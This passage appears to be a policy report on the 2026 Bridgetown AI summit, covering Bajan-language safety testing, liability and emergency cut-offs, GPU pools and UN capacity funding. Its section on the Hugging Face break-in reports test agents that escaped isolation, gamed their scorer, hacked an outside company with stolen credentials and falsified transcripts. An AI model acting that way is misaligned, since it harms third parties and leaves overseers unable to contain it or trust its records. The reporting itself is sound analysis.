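The hours below are rough estimates for the work before launch. The last column shows how much of that work Caribbean countries could do once and share.

| Work | Hours | Shareable hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and supervision | 240 | 120 |
| Software and running the test | 160 | 160 |
| Clinicians' model answers | 50 | 50 |
| Writing 1,200 prompts | 200 | 100 |
| Two people grading 2,400 answers | 160 | 80 |
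| Total | 810 | 510 |

The work would take about five person-months, split among several people, and would cost about $32,000 at $40 an hour. Monthly reviews, four retests a year and a supervisor for one day a week would add about 800 hours a year, a little under half a full-time job. The voice test would add to both figures.

Computing power for the whole test would cost about $72. This assumes that each question and answer uses 1,500 tokens, the word fragments that models process, for a total of 3.6 million tokens at $20 per million. Gaikwad ran all 600 of his prompts on one laptop in about two hours. The ministry would have more trouble finding clinicians with time to grade the answers.

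### Whether newer models will close the gap

The best argument against this effort is that developers may soon make it unnecessary. Gaikwad's 9.3 per cent is far below the 79 per cent from 2023, and he takes this as a sign that safety training has improved in other languages. The two experiments used different models and counted failures differently, so comparing them cannot show how fast the gap is closing. But the frontier models of late 2026 are far more capable than the small ones in most of these studies, and they probably handle Bajan better than the Haitian results suggest.

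Developers have also promised to do more. Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation are among the 60 partners in a language coalition that the Gates Foundation launched in September 2026, Pollard reports. In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the partners call for shared benchmarks and say model-makers should use them. The coalition hopes to reach more than three billion people in five years, so it has little reason to start with a language with fewer than 300,000 speakers.

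Wider language coverage does not guarantee safety, either. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a safety filter whose developers report that it covers 119 languages. Much of the training data for such filters is machine-translated English, and independent tests of multilingual filters have had less reassuring results. Improving a model's Bajan could even create new dangers, because the model might then fluently write harmful answers that it could not write before. Fluency also does not give a model current local information, such as a change the ministry made to a clinic's hours last week.

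The objection is therefore a good reason to reduce testing once results justify it. If several successive models did as well in Bajan as in English, the ministry could cut the language test to a small sample and spend its time testing local facts. A ministry that chose a small model to save money or keep records on its own machines would need the full test for longer.

### National or regional testing

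By the estimates above, ten countries testing separately would need 8,100 hours in total. If they shared 510 hours of the work and each did the remaining 300 itself, they would need 3,510, less than half as many. They could use the same software, medical situations and English prompts, with gaps in the prompts for local details such as emergency numbers.

They could not share everything, because the region has no single creole. People often call the former British Caribbean "English speaking", although its countries use many creoles alongside English (Clarke, Daynauth and colleagues, 2024, *GuyLingo*). Saint Lucian Patois takes most of its vocabulary from French, so a test in Jamaican Patois would show almost nothing about how well an AI handles it. Jamaican results would be more useful in Barbados, but the tests could still leave out Bajan words that matter in an emergency.

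A regional laboratory could run the tests, with each country supplying its own prompts and graders. Trinidad and Tobago is a possible host because it is one of 14 countries that have nominated institutions to an international network for AI capacity-building, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Before a laboratory opens, Barbados's health ministry could start with the 300 high-risk situations in Bajan and offer them in confidence to neighbouring countries as a model for their own.

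## Liability and the power to cut off an AI system

When a questioner in Bridgetown raised the case of a Barbadian bank hacked by an AI agent, Mottley supported making the frontier AI company behind the agent pay and letting the government use a "kill switch" to block the company's models in an emergency. She wanted the kill switch to be a condition of the sale, allAfrica reported, because a buyer had to be able to tell the seller "that's it. No more".

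Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and a court usually decides on it long after the event. An emergency cut-off is a buyer government's power to stop the use of an AI system in its territory during an incident. A developer's shutdown goes further, because the company stops running the model on its computers and customers everywhere lose access. A government with an emergency cut-off could still be unable to make the developer shut the model down.

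People use "kill switch" for different powers to stop AI. In July 2026, Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reported that American lawmakers wanted their government to be able to order dangerous AI tools turned off. In *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, Popowicz (2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wanted a switch in place before regulation arrived. On the day of the summit, International Business Times' *US Banks Tighten Controls On AI Agents. Emergency 'Kill Switches' Under Review* (2026) reported that American banks were considering switches for their own agents.

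### The break-in at Hugging Face

The banks were reacting to a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in the test isolated from the internet and from one another. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their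 written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

No customer had directed these agents, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. The question put to Mottley was therefore realistic, although the agents were seeking information about a test and a thief would want money. Less than three weeks before the summit, Barbadian regulators reported no measurable evidence that AI currently posed a systemic risk to the country's financial system, though they wanted closer monitoring, according to *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* (Joseph, 2026). A theft could still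 cause serious losses at one bank without threatening the whole system.

### Who would pay for a hacked bank

If an AI agent stole $10 million from a Barbadian bank and copied its customers' records, the bank would probably have to replace the missing deposits and pay for repairs. Customers could face fraud for years, and shops might lose a weekend's card payments. The bank would be the most likely claimant because its loss would be the largest and the easiest to measure. Its customers might sue the bank for poor security.

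The bank's chances of recovering its loss would depend on who was running the agent. If the bank had bought it, its contract with the seller would probably decide the matter. Software companies often limit their liability to about a year's fees, so a bank paying $200,000 a year might recover 2 per cent of its loss. If a criminal had used the model through an ordinary account, the criminal would owe the money but might never be found. The developer would argue that it was not responsible for a crime committed with a general-purpose tool.

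The bank would have its strongest case against the developer if the agent had escaped from the developer's own test, because the developer would have no customer to blame and no contract limiting what it had to pay.

The bank would still have to prove its claim, which in Barbados, as in other countries with English-style common law, would usually be for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused the loss. The developer would reply that it had never dealt with the bank, and judges are often wary of claims for purely financial loss. But after July, frontier companies could not easily argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

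Under strict liability, the bank would not have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to connect the agent to the theft. Florida's attorney general pleaded both negligence and strict liability in a June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT, PPC Land (2026) reported. Lawyers often plead several theories when they do not know which one a court will accept.

Evidence may be the hardest part. METR wants outside investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, with six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts to study and roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They still found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

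Those investigators were invited, whereas a bank suing for $10 million would be an opponent. American law allows people in foreign court cases to ask a US federal judge for evidence held by an American company, but the bank would need to know what to ask for. Barbados could help by changing the burden of proof. For instance, its parliament could require developers to keep records of what their agents do, and let judges presume fault if a developer can't produce them.

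### Suing a Californian company from Barbados

A court needs jurisdiction, the legal authority to decide a case. Barbadian procedure broadly follows the English model, in which a judge can allow a claim against a foreign company if the damage happened locally. The bank would therefore have a good chance of having its case heard in Barbados, unless it had signed terms that sent disputes to California or to private arbitration.

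Collecting the money would be harder. A frontier company is unlikely to own much in Barbados, though a judge might redirect payments that local customers owed it. For the rest, the bank would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. No treaty obliges American courts to do so, but California law generally lets them enforce a foreign award of money if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction. That law excludes fines and penalties, so the bank could use it to collect compensation, but the Barbadian government could not use it to collect a fine.

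All this could take years. Hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The central bank sued a Philippine bank in New York in 2019, over accounts that had received the money, and was still in court there five years later. A Barbadian bank with a smaller loss might give up before its case was decided.

California can act far more directly. On 16 November, a week before the summit, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, where the company is based, over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says the case rests on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only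 27.

According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted each of the 700 agents as one violation by each defendant, they would owe $3.5 million in total. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more.

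California had legal power over OpenAI before the attack. Bonta's office supervises the charitable assets that OpenAI's controlling non-profit holds in the state. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed when OpenAI restructured, the company agreed to keep its headquarters in California, make senior managers available to Bonta's office every quarter, and accept the San Francisco court's authority over disputes about the agreement. Bonta's office served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September 2026 and filed its case less than seven weeks later.

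Barbados has no headquarters to keep or charity to supervise, and a Barbadian subpoena would have little force in San Francisco. Barbados could still copy the clause about courts. A company that accepted the authority of Barbadian judges in a government contract could not later argue that they had no right to hear a dispute about that contract. The clause would not help a private bank that was not a party to the contract.

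Barbadians might also benefit if Bonta wins, since safer testing in San Francisco would protect banks everywhere. But he represents Californians, and he could settle the case on terms that protect only them.

### What a cut-off would stop

Cutting off an AI system in an emergency requires a legal right and a technical means. The government would need a contract that let it stop using a system at once without penalty, and a law to order private banks to stop using one. Someone would also have to know which accounts and passwords to disable. If a bank's own AI agent started making false payments, staff could cancel its passwords and disconnect it from the model within minutes, but they would still have to recover the money and check what else the agent had changed.

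Cutting off Barbadian customers would stop only agents using Barbadian accounts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's systems, so Hugging Face could block their connections, but only OpenAI could shut them down. In a similar attack on Barbados, an incident response team would have to keep the intruder out while someone persuaded the developer to shut it down. A contract could require the developer to answer an emergency number at any hour and to stop any of its own agents that attacked Barbadian networks.

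Banks may also use a model without buying it directly. A Canadian company might sell a fraud-detection service that sends each query to an American model, and a bank's parent company in Toronto might hold the contract. The Barbadian government would have no agreement with either supplier and might not know which model was involved. The central bank could ask every bank for a list of the models its important services depend on. This would take little effort, and the list would also be useful in an ordinary outage.

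Blocking a developer's website is a cruder method. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made changes and restored the service about four weeks later. Meanwhile, many Italians looked for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country. Barbados's data protection law closely follows European law, so its commissioner may already have a similar power. However, OpenAI had more to lose in Italy, which has about 59 million people and belongs to the European Union, than it would in Barbados.

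Openly released models are different because a copy runs without the developer's help. The Barbadian government could stop a copy on its own server by turning the server off, but neither it nor the developer could stop a copy on a criminal's laptop abroad. Suing the developer would also be difficult, because licences for open models normally disclaim responsibility for what users do.

Liability is therefore most promising against a developer whose own agent escapes, while a cut-off works best on a product the government has bought. Mottley's answer fits the second case well, since she spoke of "what I'm buying from you". A cut-off might be of no use to the bank in the question.

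The power to cut off an AI system could also do harm. If the health ministry's assistant went offline, patients would phone clinics that no longer had the staff to answer. An attacker could stage a false alarm to trigger the shutdown. The ministry would need a fallback that staff had practised using. A government could also invoke an emergency to remove a tool its critics were using. A sensible law would end any cut-off after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it.

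### The American order of June 2026

Mottley asked whether a buyer could switch a system off. Customers around the world had learned in June that the seller's government could do so too. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, probably because it could not check every user's nationality that quickly.

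The two sides explained the order differently. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, feared that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might use Anthropic's models. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

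Mythos returned on 26 June for selected American companies and agencies, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union had won access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later. CEPA, a Washington research organisation, pointed out that the order hurt defenders as well as possible attackers.

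The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report on the argument that followed. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a real "kill-switch" over essential technology. On 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in a cable to reject that description, arguing that pausing narrow uses of a technology was different and that no government "magic button" existed. The law professor Théodore Christakis agreed in part, arguing in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was probably a response to a security problem and should not be read as a deliberate weapon against Europe or other allies.

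Christakis may be right about the motive, but a hospital that relied on Fable would have lost it regardless. Mottley could ask suppliers for notice before they withdrew a model, but they would still have to obey an American order. A second supplier or a downloaded open model would be better protection. The June order left Anthropic's other models running, so customers who could switch quickly had an alternative.

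### Whether a small buyer can set terms

Bargaining power depends on what each side loses if there is no deal. If one in five Barbadians paid a frontier developer $20 a month for an AI service, the developer would earn about $13 million a year, too little to make it accept unlimited liability for hacked banks. Without the service, though, Barbadian businesses could fall behind competitors abroad.

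Barbados would probably get a clause letting the government stop using the system at once and without penalty. Customers can already stop using most software, so the supplier would give up little by agreeing. Barbados would have far more trouble getting the company to pay for a theft, because one large claim could exceed everything the company earned in the country.

Suppliers can also leave. During the 2010s, large international banks closed many of the accounts they held for Caribbean banks, partly because the accounts earned too little to justify the cost of checking for money laundering. Belize was among the worst affected countries. An AI company facing a special Barbadian law might likewise decide that serving the island was not worth the legal expense. Barbados could reduce that risk by using a standard contract that other governments accept.

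Joint purchasing through CARICOM would make the market bigger. On the same assumptions, CARICOM's seven million people outside Haiti would be worth about $336 million a year, 25 times as much as Barbadians alone. Governments cannot bargain for every private subscriber, but they could negotiate one contract for ministries, hospitals and schools and let local banks use the same terms. Several eastern Caribbean governments have bought medicines together since the 1980s and paid less as a result. However, many medicines have several makers, while only a few companies sell frontier AI.

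Even large buyers and regulators see a reason to act together. Pennsylvania, with about 13 million people, joined other American states in demanding answers from OpenAI after the July attack, according to the state attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The June order may have helped buyers a little. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that it undercut the administration's own campaign to sell American AI abroad. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the former Commerce Department adviser Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would, at the margin, turn towards openly released Chinese models. Rubio told diplomats in his cable to promise that AI infrastructure built by American companies would belong to the customer. Buyers with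 an alternative can ask for more, and a CARICOM negotiator could ask for that promise in writing.

The same cable told diplomats to oppose foreign rules that restrict American technology companies. The American ambassador might object to a Caribbean law making foreign developers pay for every AI-assisted theft, but a cut-off clause in a government's own contract would probably attract little attention.

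President Macron has proposed opening markets only to companies that accept the Paris Call's principles. This would use the bargaining power of larger markets, since a company that refused could lose customers in every country that applied the condition. If the European Union, with about 450 million people, adopted it, developers might find it easier to follow the same principles everywhere, and Barbados would then benefit without having to bargain.

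France cannot do this alone, because the European Union sets trade policy for all its members. Agreeing to principles is also much easier than obeying them, so the condition would protect a Barbadian bank only if it included duties that someone could check, such as reporting escaped agents, and a penalty for breaking them. The United States would probably oppose the condition as a trade barrier.

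### Guterres at the Security Council

On 24 November, the day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that the companies that build AI systems had to be held accountable and that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", Xinhua reported. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account.

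Two of his examples show how a treaty could help the bank. The Montreal Convention of 1999 makes an airline pay for a passenger's death or injury, up to a set limit, even if the airline was not careless, and often lets the victim's side sue in the passenger's home country. Treaties on nuclear accidents make the plant's operator pay without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance, but they usually send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. That rule could send the bank's claim back to California if an agent escaped in San Francisco, so the airline rule would suit Barbados better.

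Guterres did not tell the Council which court should hear such claims or who should compensate victims. Both treaty systems took years to negotiate, and airlines and power companies wanted limits on what they might owe. AI companies may eventually want the same limits, particularly if juries start awarding large sums against them. In the meantime, a Barbadian bank could look for insurance that covers theft by AI agents. After a theft, the insurer would pay the bank and then decide whether to sue OpenAI.

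## Sharing the benefits: money, computing power and skills

Compensation and cut-offs deal with the harm AI could do in Barbados, but the summit also covered what poorer and smaller countries could gain from AI. Finland's transport ministry said afterwards that the summit's main message included sharing AI's benefits more evenly, Telecompaper reported. Almost anyone can agree to that goal, partly because it can mean four different things.

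### Four meanings of "sharing the benefits"

Access means people can use finished AI services, such as a chatbot or a program that reads X-rays. The ability to adapt and build means a Barbadian team has the skills, data and computing power to change an existing model for local schools or courts. A share of the income means some of what AI companies earn reaches countries where they have customers but no offices. Public goods are benefits that nobody has to buy, such as a better hurricane forecast, which protects every household on an island, including those without a computer.

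Increasing one of these benefits can reduce another. Paying a foreign developer $13 million a year for subscriptions would improve Barbadians' access to AI, but the money would leave the country.

The Bridgetown summit dealt mainly with access to AI and the ability to build it. One roundtable covered access and inclusion, participants proposed shared computing power, and the Call to Action included a request for more investment in AI capacity. According to Global Issues, Guterres planned to mention hurricane forecasting as one of AI's benefits in his opening remarks.

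No published account of the day mentions a proposal to share AI companies' income, though such proposals exist. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI developers promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Mottley argued in 2024 that big technology firms should help pay for problems they contribute to, but the profits she discussed in Bridgetown were those of oil and gas companies.

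### The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building

Guterres's main proposal for narrowing the gap was the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. At the closing press conference he said the UN General Assembly had proposed it. Verum Signal rated this claim unsupported, because he had proposed it to the Assembly himself. The idea came from the UN's High-level Advisory Body, which recommended a global fund in September 2024. That same month, the Assembly asked Guterres for voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity.

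Guterres's reply, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable connections, unstable electricity and very few specialists, while tier 4 countries develop their own large models. The Global Fund would concentrate on tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. It would give each country a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models, and a national AI strategy. Guterres estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years.

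By February 2026 he had settled on the top of that range. "Our target is $3 billion," he said in New Delhi, according to UN News (2026).

Barbados has reliable electricity and internet, so it probably belongs in tier 1 or above and would not be first in line. Still, the tiers measure what a country can do with AI, which suits Barbados better than the average-income test Mottley has fought at the World Bank.

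A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide the Global Fund's decisions, and independent technical panels would assess the projects. Smaller donors and civil society would have an advisory group. Guterres also wanted contributions and decisions to be public, and the Global Fund to close once it had met its goals. He did not say how many seats recipients would get, and a committee run by donors could favour projects that help the donors' own companies.

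### Where $3 billion might come from

All contributions would be voluntary. Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money. Guterres listed several ways to add to it, including donations from large technology platforms, which could give between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion in transactions, close to a year of the world's online retail sales.

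He cited a charge on airline tickets as a precedent. It has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, an international health agency. That is a success, but it took almost two decades to raise less than the Global Fund wants at the start. Passengers in France and other participating countries also have to pay the charge, whereas technology companies could stop donating at any time.

Barbados may be better suited to a deal in which a creditor cancels part of its debt if the government spends an equivalent amount on AI capacity. It made similar deals in 2022 and 2024, when it refinanced debt on cheaper terms and committed the savings to marine conservation and water projects. AI would have to compete with such projects for money, and a finance minister might reasonably decide that sewage treatment was more urgent.

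After submitting the financing report, Guterres said he would soon begin consultations on the Global Fund, according to the United Nations. In July 2026 he was about to present recommendations, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In Bridgetown in November, he still called the fund "proposed". The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Assembly's request, marks the first milestone, delivery of the report, as completed. No government or company is publicly known to have pledged money.

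The target is tiny beside what the largest technology companies spend. Fortune reported their plans for capital spending in 2026, most of it on data centres and equipment, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion:

220 + 205 + 170 + 145 = $740 billion

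Three billion dollars is about 0.4 per cent of that total, or what the four companies together spend in a day and a half. The money exists, but the companies may not have a reason to give it away. They expect a return on their data centres, and a grant to train officials in Dominica might never earn them anything.

For the recipients, $3 billion is useful but not transformative. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. An equal division would give each about $33 million, or $8 million to $16 million a year if spread over two to four years. That could pay for a good training programme and a response team on a small island, but it would make little difference in a country the size of Ethiopia.

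### Shared regional pools of GPUs

Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly provide countries with a basic level of computing power. Xinhua reported that they wanted to do this through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Nobody has published a size, an owner or a budget for such a pool, but countries elsewhere already share large computers.

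The best model for small states may be LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland that opened in 2022. The European Union paid about half the cost, and a group of European countries paid the rest. Each country in the group gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. Iceland, one of the members, is far too small to have justified such a machine alone. Researchers have used LUMI to train open models for Finnish and other languages that large companies had served poorly. But the Caribbean cannot copy LUMI's budget of more than €200 million, its cheap hydroelectric power or its cold climate.

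A Caribbean pool would be far smaller. With 64 GPUs in eight servers, for example, it could provide about 560,000 GPU-hours a year, the unit managers use to allocate computing time. Users would submit jobs to a queue, and scheduling software would start each job when enough GPUs were free. The managers might guarantee half the hours to member governments, let universities and companies compete for 30 per cent, and keep the rest for teaching and emergencies. If a storm was approaching, the software could pause a student's project and run flood maps instead.

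Dividing the guaranteed half would be a political problem. An equal split among CARICOM's 14 UN members would give Barbados about 20,000 GPU-hours a year. A split by population would give Barbados about 4,000 hours and Haiti more than 60 per cent of the total. A split by contribution, as with LUMI, would favour the members that could pay. Twenty thousand hours would be enough to adapt a medium-sized open model about 100 times, if each attempt occupied one server for a day.

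The pool is too small to build a frontier model. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024 that is now far behind the best models. The Caribbean pool would need 55 years to do the same work.

CARICOM could own the machines through a regional body, such as the University of the West Indies, and place them wherever power was cheap and reliable. Trinidad is a strong candidate because it has natural gas and subsidised electricity and lies south of most hurricane tracks. The other governments would need a contract guaranteeing their share, since the host could otherwise put its own users first in an emergency.

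### Buying the chips or renting them

The yearly estimates below compare buying 64 GPUs with renting the same amount of useful time from a cloud company. Chip prices change quickly, so the estimates use round assumptions instead of suppliers' quotations. A server with eight GPUs costs $400,000, and the network, storage, cooling and backup power cost another $800,000 in total. The equipment lasts four years and is busy 60 per cent of the time. Electricity costs 30 cents a kilowatt-hour in Barbados and 5 cents in Trinidad, and renting costs $3 per GPU-hour.

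| Yearly cost | Owned, in Barbados | Owned, in Trinidad | Rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | none |
| Electricity | $290,000 | $50,000 | none |
| Engineers | $400,000 | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| GPU rental | none | none | $1,010,000 |
| Total | $1,690,000 | $1,450,000 | $1,090,000 |

Even the most expensive option would cost only about 24 cents a year for each CARICOM resident outside Haiti. But renting is cheaper, because a cloud customer pays only for the hours it uses. A pool in Barbados would have to be busy 96 per cent of the time to match the rental price, and one in Trinidad 81 per cent. Few shared machines are that busy, especially in their first years, when many potential users are still learning. If rental prices rose to $5 an hour, the pool in Barbados would break even at 57 per cent use, so a long chip shortage could make owning cheaper than renting.

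The pool would still have good reasons to own some machines. A hospital might be unwilling, or legally unable, to send patients' records abroad. The American order of June 2026, which took two of Anthropic's models away from foreign customers, is also a warning to anyone who rents from an American cloud company. Owned chips would keep running after such an order, although the pool would still need foreign spare parts and software updates. Local engineers would also learn more by running a machine than by renting one.

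Two schemes elsewhere suggest a cheaper way to start, in which countries pool a budget without pooling hardware. India's government subsidises the use of tens of thousands of privately owned GPUs, and approved researchers and start-ups pay less than a dollar an hour. Chile's national AI centre led the development of Latam-GPT, an open model for Latin America, with partners in several countries. The first version reportedly cost about $550,000, and the team trained it on rented machines.

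CARICOM could test demand for a year by renting 50,000 GPU-hours for $150,000 and recording who used them. Heavy use would justify buying servers. If most of the hours went unused, the governments would have learned at little cost that they lacked something other than computing power.

A pool of computing power would mainly help those who want to adapt models or work with sensitive data. Safety testing would not justify buying it, because nearly all the cost of testing is staff time.

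### Faster access or stronger skills

Brad Smith of Microsoft argued at the summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South, allAfrica reported. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about a quarter of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with about one in seven in the global South. The case for faster adoption is strong. A national strategy due in 2029 does not help a nurse in Guyana who could benefit from an AI tool today. People also learn to use a technology by using it, so a country that waits for perfect institutions may fall further behind each year.

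Smith's company also sells AI services and the cloud computing they run on, so faster adoption would bring it customers. He may still be right, but this is a reason to ask what happens after the first free year. Guterres's financing report describes a bargain in which companies would offer services cheaply in exchange for access to new markets and talent. A ministry that built its records system on one company's free credits might find it very expensive to leave.

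Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamian minister for innovation and national development, placed more emphasis on skills. The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) covers two events he attended in New York on 21 September, two months before the Bridgetown summit. He warned that access would mean little unless small states could apply the technology to their own conditions and rely on it in a crisis. He wanted development lenders to be as ambitious about training people as they had been about helping countries adopt technology. He also wanted Caribbean states to pool experts and resources while each kept control of critical decisions.

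Bastian also asked for forecasting tools, satellite images and early-warning systems to become easier for small states to get. He and Smith disagree mainly about what money should pay for first. Smith's order is right if people learn the skills by using the tools, but early spending should go to training if untrained users become dependent on a supplier or fail to notice its mistakes.

Few training programmes measure their results well. Guterres's report praises a German course for officials, saying that more than 87 per cent of graduates had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". One official cannot implement a national strategy, and governments that send staff on such a course probably already had a strategy under way. A better measure would be whether graduates could find a serious fault in an AI system before their ministry bought it.

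Training also fails if the graduates emigrate. The report suggests incentives for graduates to stay and ways for experts abroad to help their home countries. For the assumed price of one eight-GPU server, CARICOM could pay ten people $40,000 each for a year of work and training in a regional laboratory, if they agreed to spend the next two years working in a Caribbean public service.

### Storm forecasts

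Hurricane forecasting supports much of Smith's argument. The US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasts cover the Caribbean, has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's model now predicts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Barbadians get much of this benefit without buying models or chips. The forecast is a public good, and it would have been foolish to withhold it until every island had trained its own AI specialists.

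An extra day's warning saves lives and property only if people can act on it. Forecasters had warned of Hurricane Beryl before it passed south of Barbados on 1 July 2024, but the waves still wrecked or damaged much of the island's fishing fleet, including boats sheltering in harbour. More places to lift boats out of the water might have saved more of them than a better forecast of the storm's path.

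Local knowledge also matters more as forecasts cover smaller areas. A global model can predict where a storm will go, but a disaster office needs to know which roads in each parish will flood. That takes detailed maps, rain gauges and people who remember where it flooded before. The Caribbean Institute for Meteorology and Hydrology, based in Barbados, already trains forecasters for the region and would be a sensible place to develop such warnings. An AI weather model can produce a forecast in minutes on one chip, so the institute would need staff and good data long before it needed 64 GPUs.

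### Health care

Bastian's argument is stronger for health care. A confident wrong answer can harm patients who never learn that it was wrong, so a Barbadian health assistant would need testing in Bajan before its launch.

An experiment in Kenya suggests how much training can matter. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The study did not show that patients recovered better. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the research.

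At first, though, the Kenyan clinicians often left the most serious warnings unresolved. This became much less common after the clinics gave them coaching and feedback. Access to the tool made the improvement possible, and training helped the staff use it. A clinician always stood between the software and the patient, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that patients use alone.

Barbados can therefore decide how quickly to adopt AI for each use separately. It can adopt a tool quickly if a competent person checks the output and the service can continue without the tool. It should train staff and test the tool first if members of the public will act directly on the answers, or if leaving the supplier would be difficult.

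### From pledges to payments

Twelve days before the Bridgetown summit, Mottley told other leaders at COP31 that pledges were not payments. She also urged citizens everywhere to press their governments to act, Williams reported. Her deputy, Santia Bradshaw, had called on developed countries to honour their commitments two weeks earlier (Moonsammy, 2026, *Bradshaw asks developed countries to honour commitments*).

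They had reason to be impatient. In 2009 rich countries set a goal of providing $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but didn't reach it until 2022. In 2022 governments also agreed to create the loss and damage fund, which helps developing countries after climate disasters. By late 2025 governments had pledged nearly $800 million to the fund and paid in roughly half.

The fund's board met in Bridgetown in April 2025 and adopted rules for a $250 million start-up phase, with grants of $5 million to $20 million. Those amounts are small compared with the cost of recovering from a major disaster. According to Verum Signal, the fund set aside $20 million for the floods in Nepal in August 2026, its first response to a single disaster. That was less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost of recovery, which implies a total of more than $2 billion. Nepal secured a second $20 million, but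 the two sums together would still cover less than 2 per cent.

The loss and damage fund first responded to a single disaster almost four years after countries agreed to create it. The Global Fund was recommended in September 2024, so at the same pace it would make its first comparable grant in mid-2028. By then, the models that countries were preparing for in Bridgetown would be long out of date.

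AI funding could move faster than climate funding, since donors have more to gain. Some rich countries resist paying for climate damage because they fear admitting legal responsibility. An AI company that trains officials or gives away computing time may win future customers. But for the same reason, companies will probably choose the countries with the best markets and give their own products instead of money.

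Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did roughly that in October 2026 when it promised British AI safety researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years. The researchers will get capacity from British cloud companies but no cash, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The promise averages $50 million a year, 2 per cent of which would pay for all the rented GPU time in the Caribbean estimate. Such gifts are useful, but recipients should ask how the donor valued them, when the credits expire and whether they can switch suppliers afterwards.

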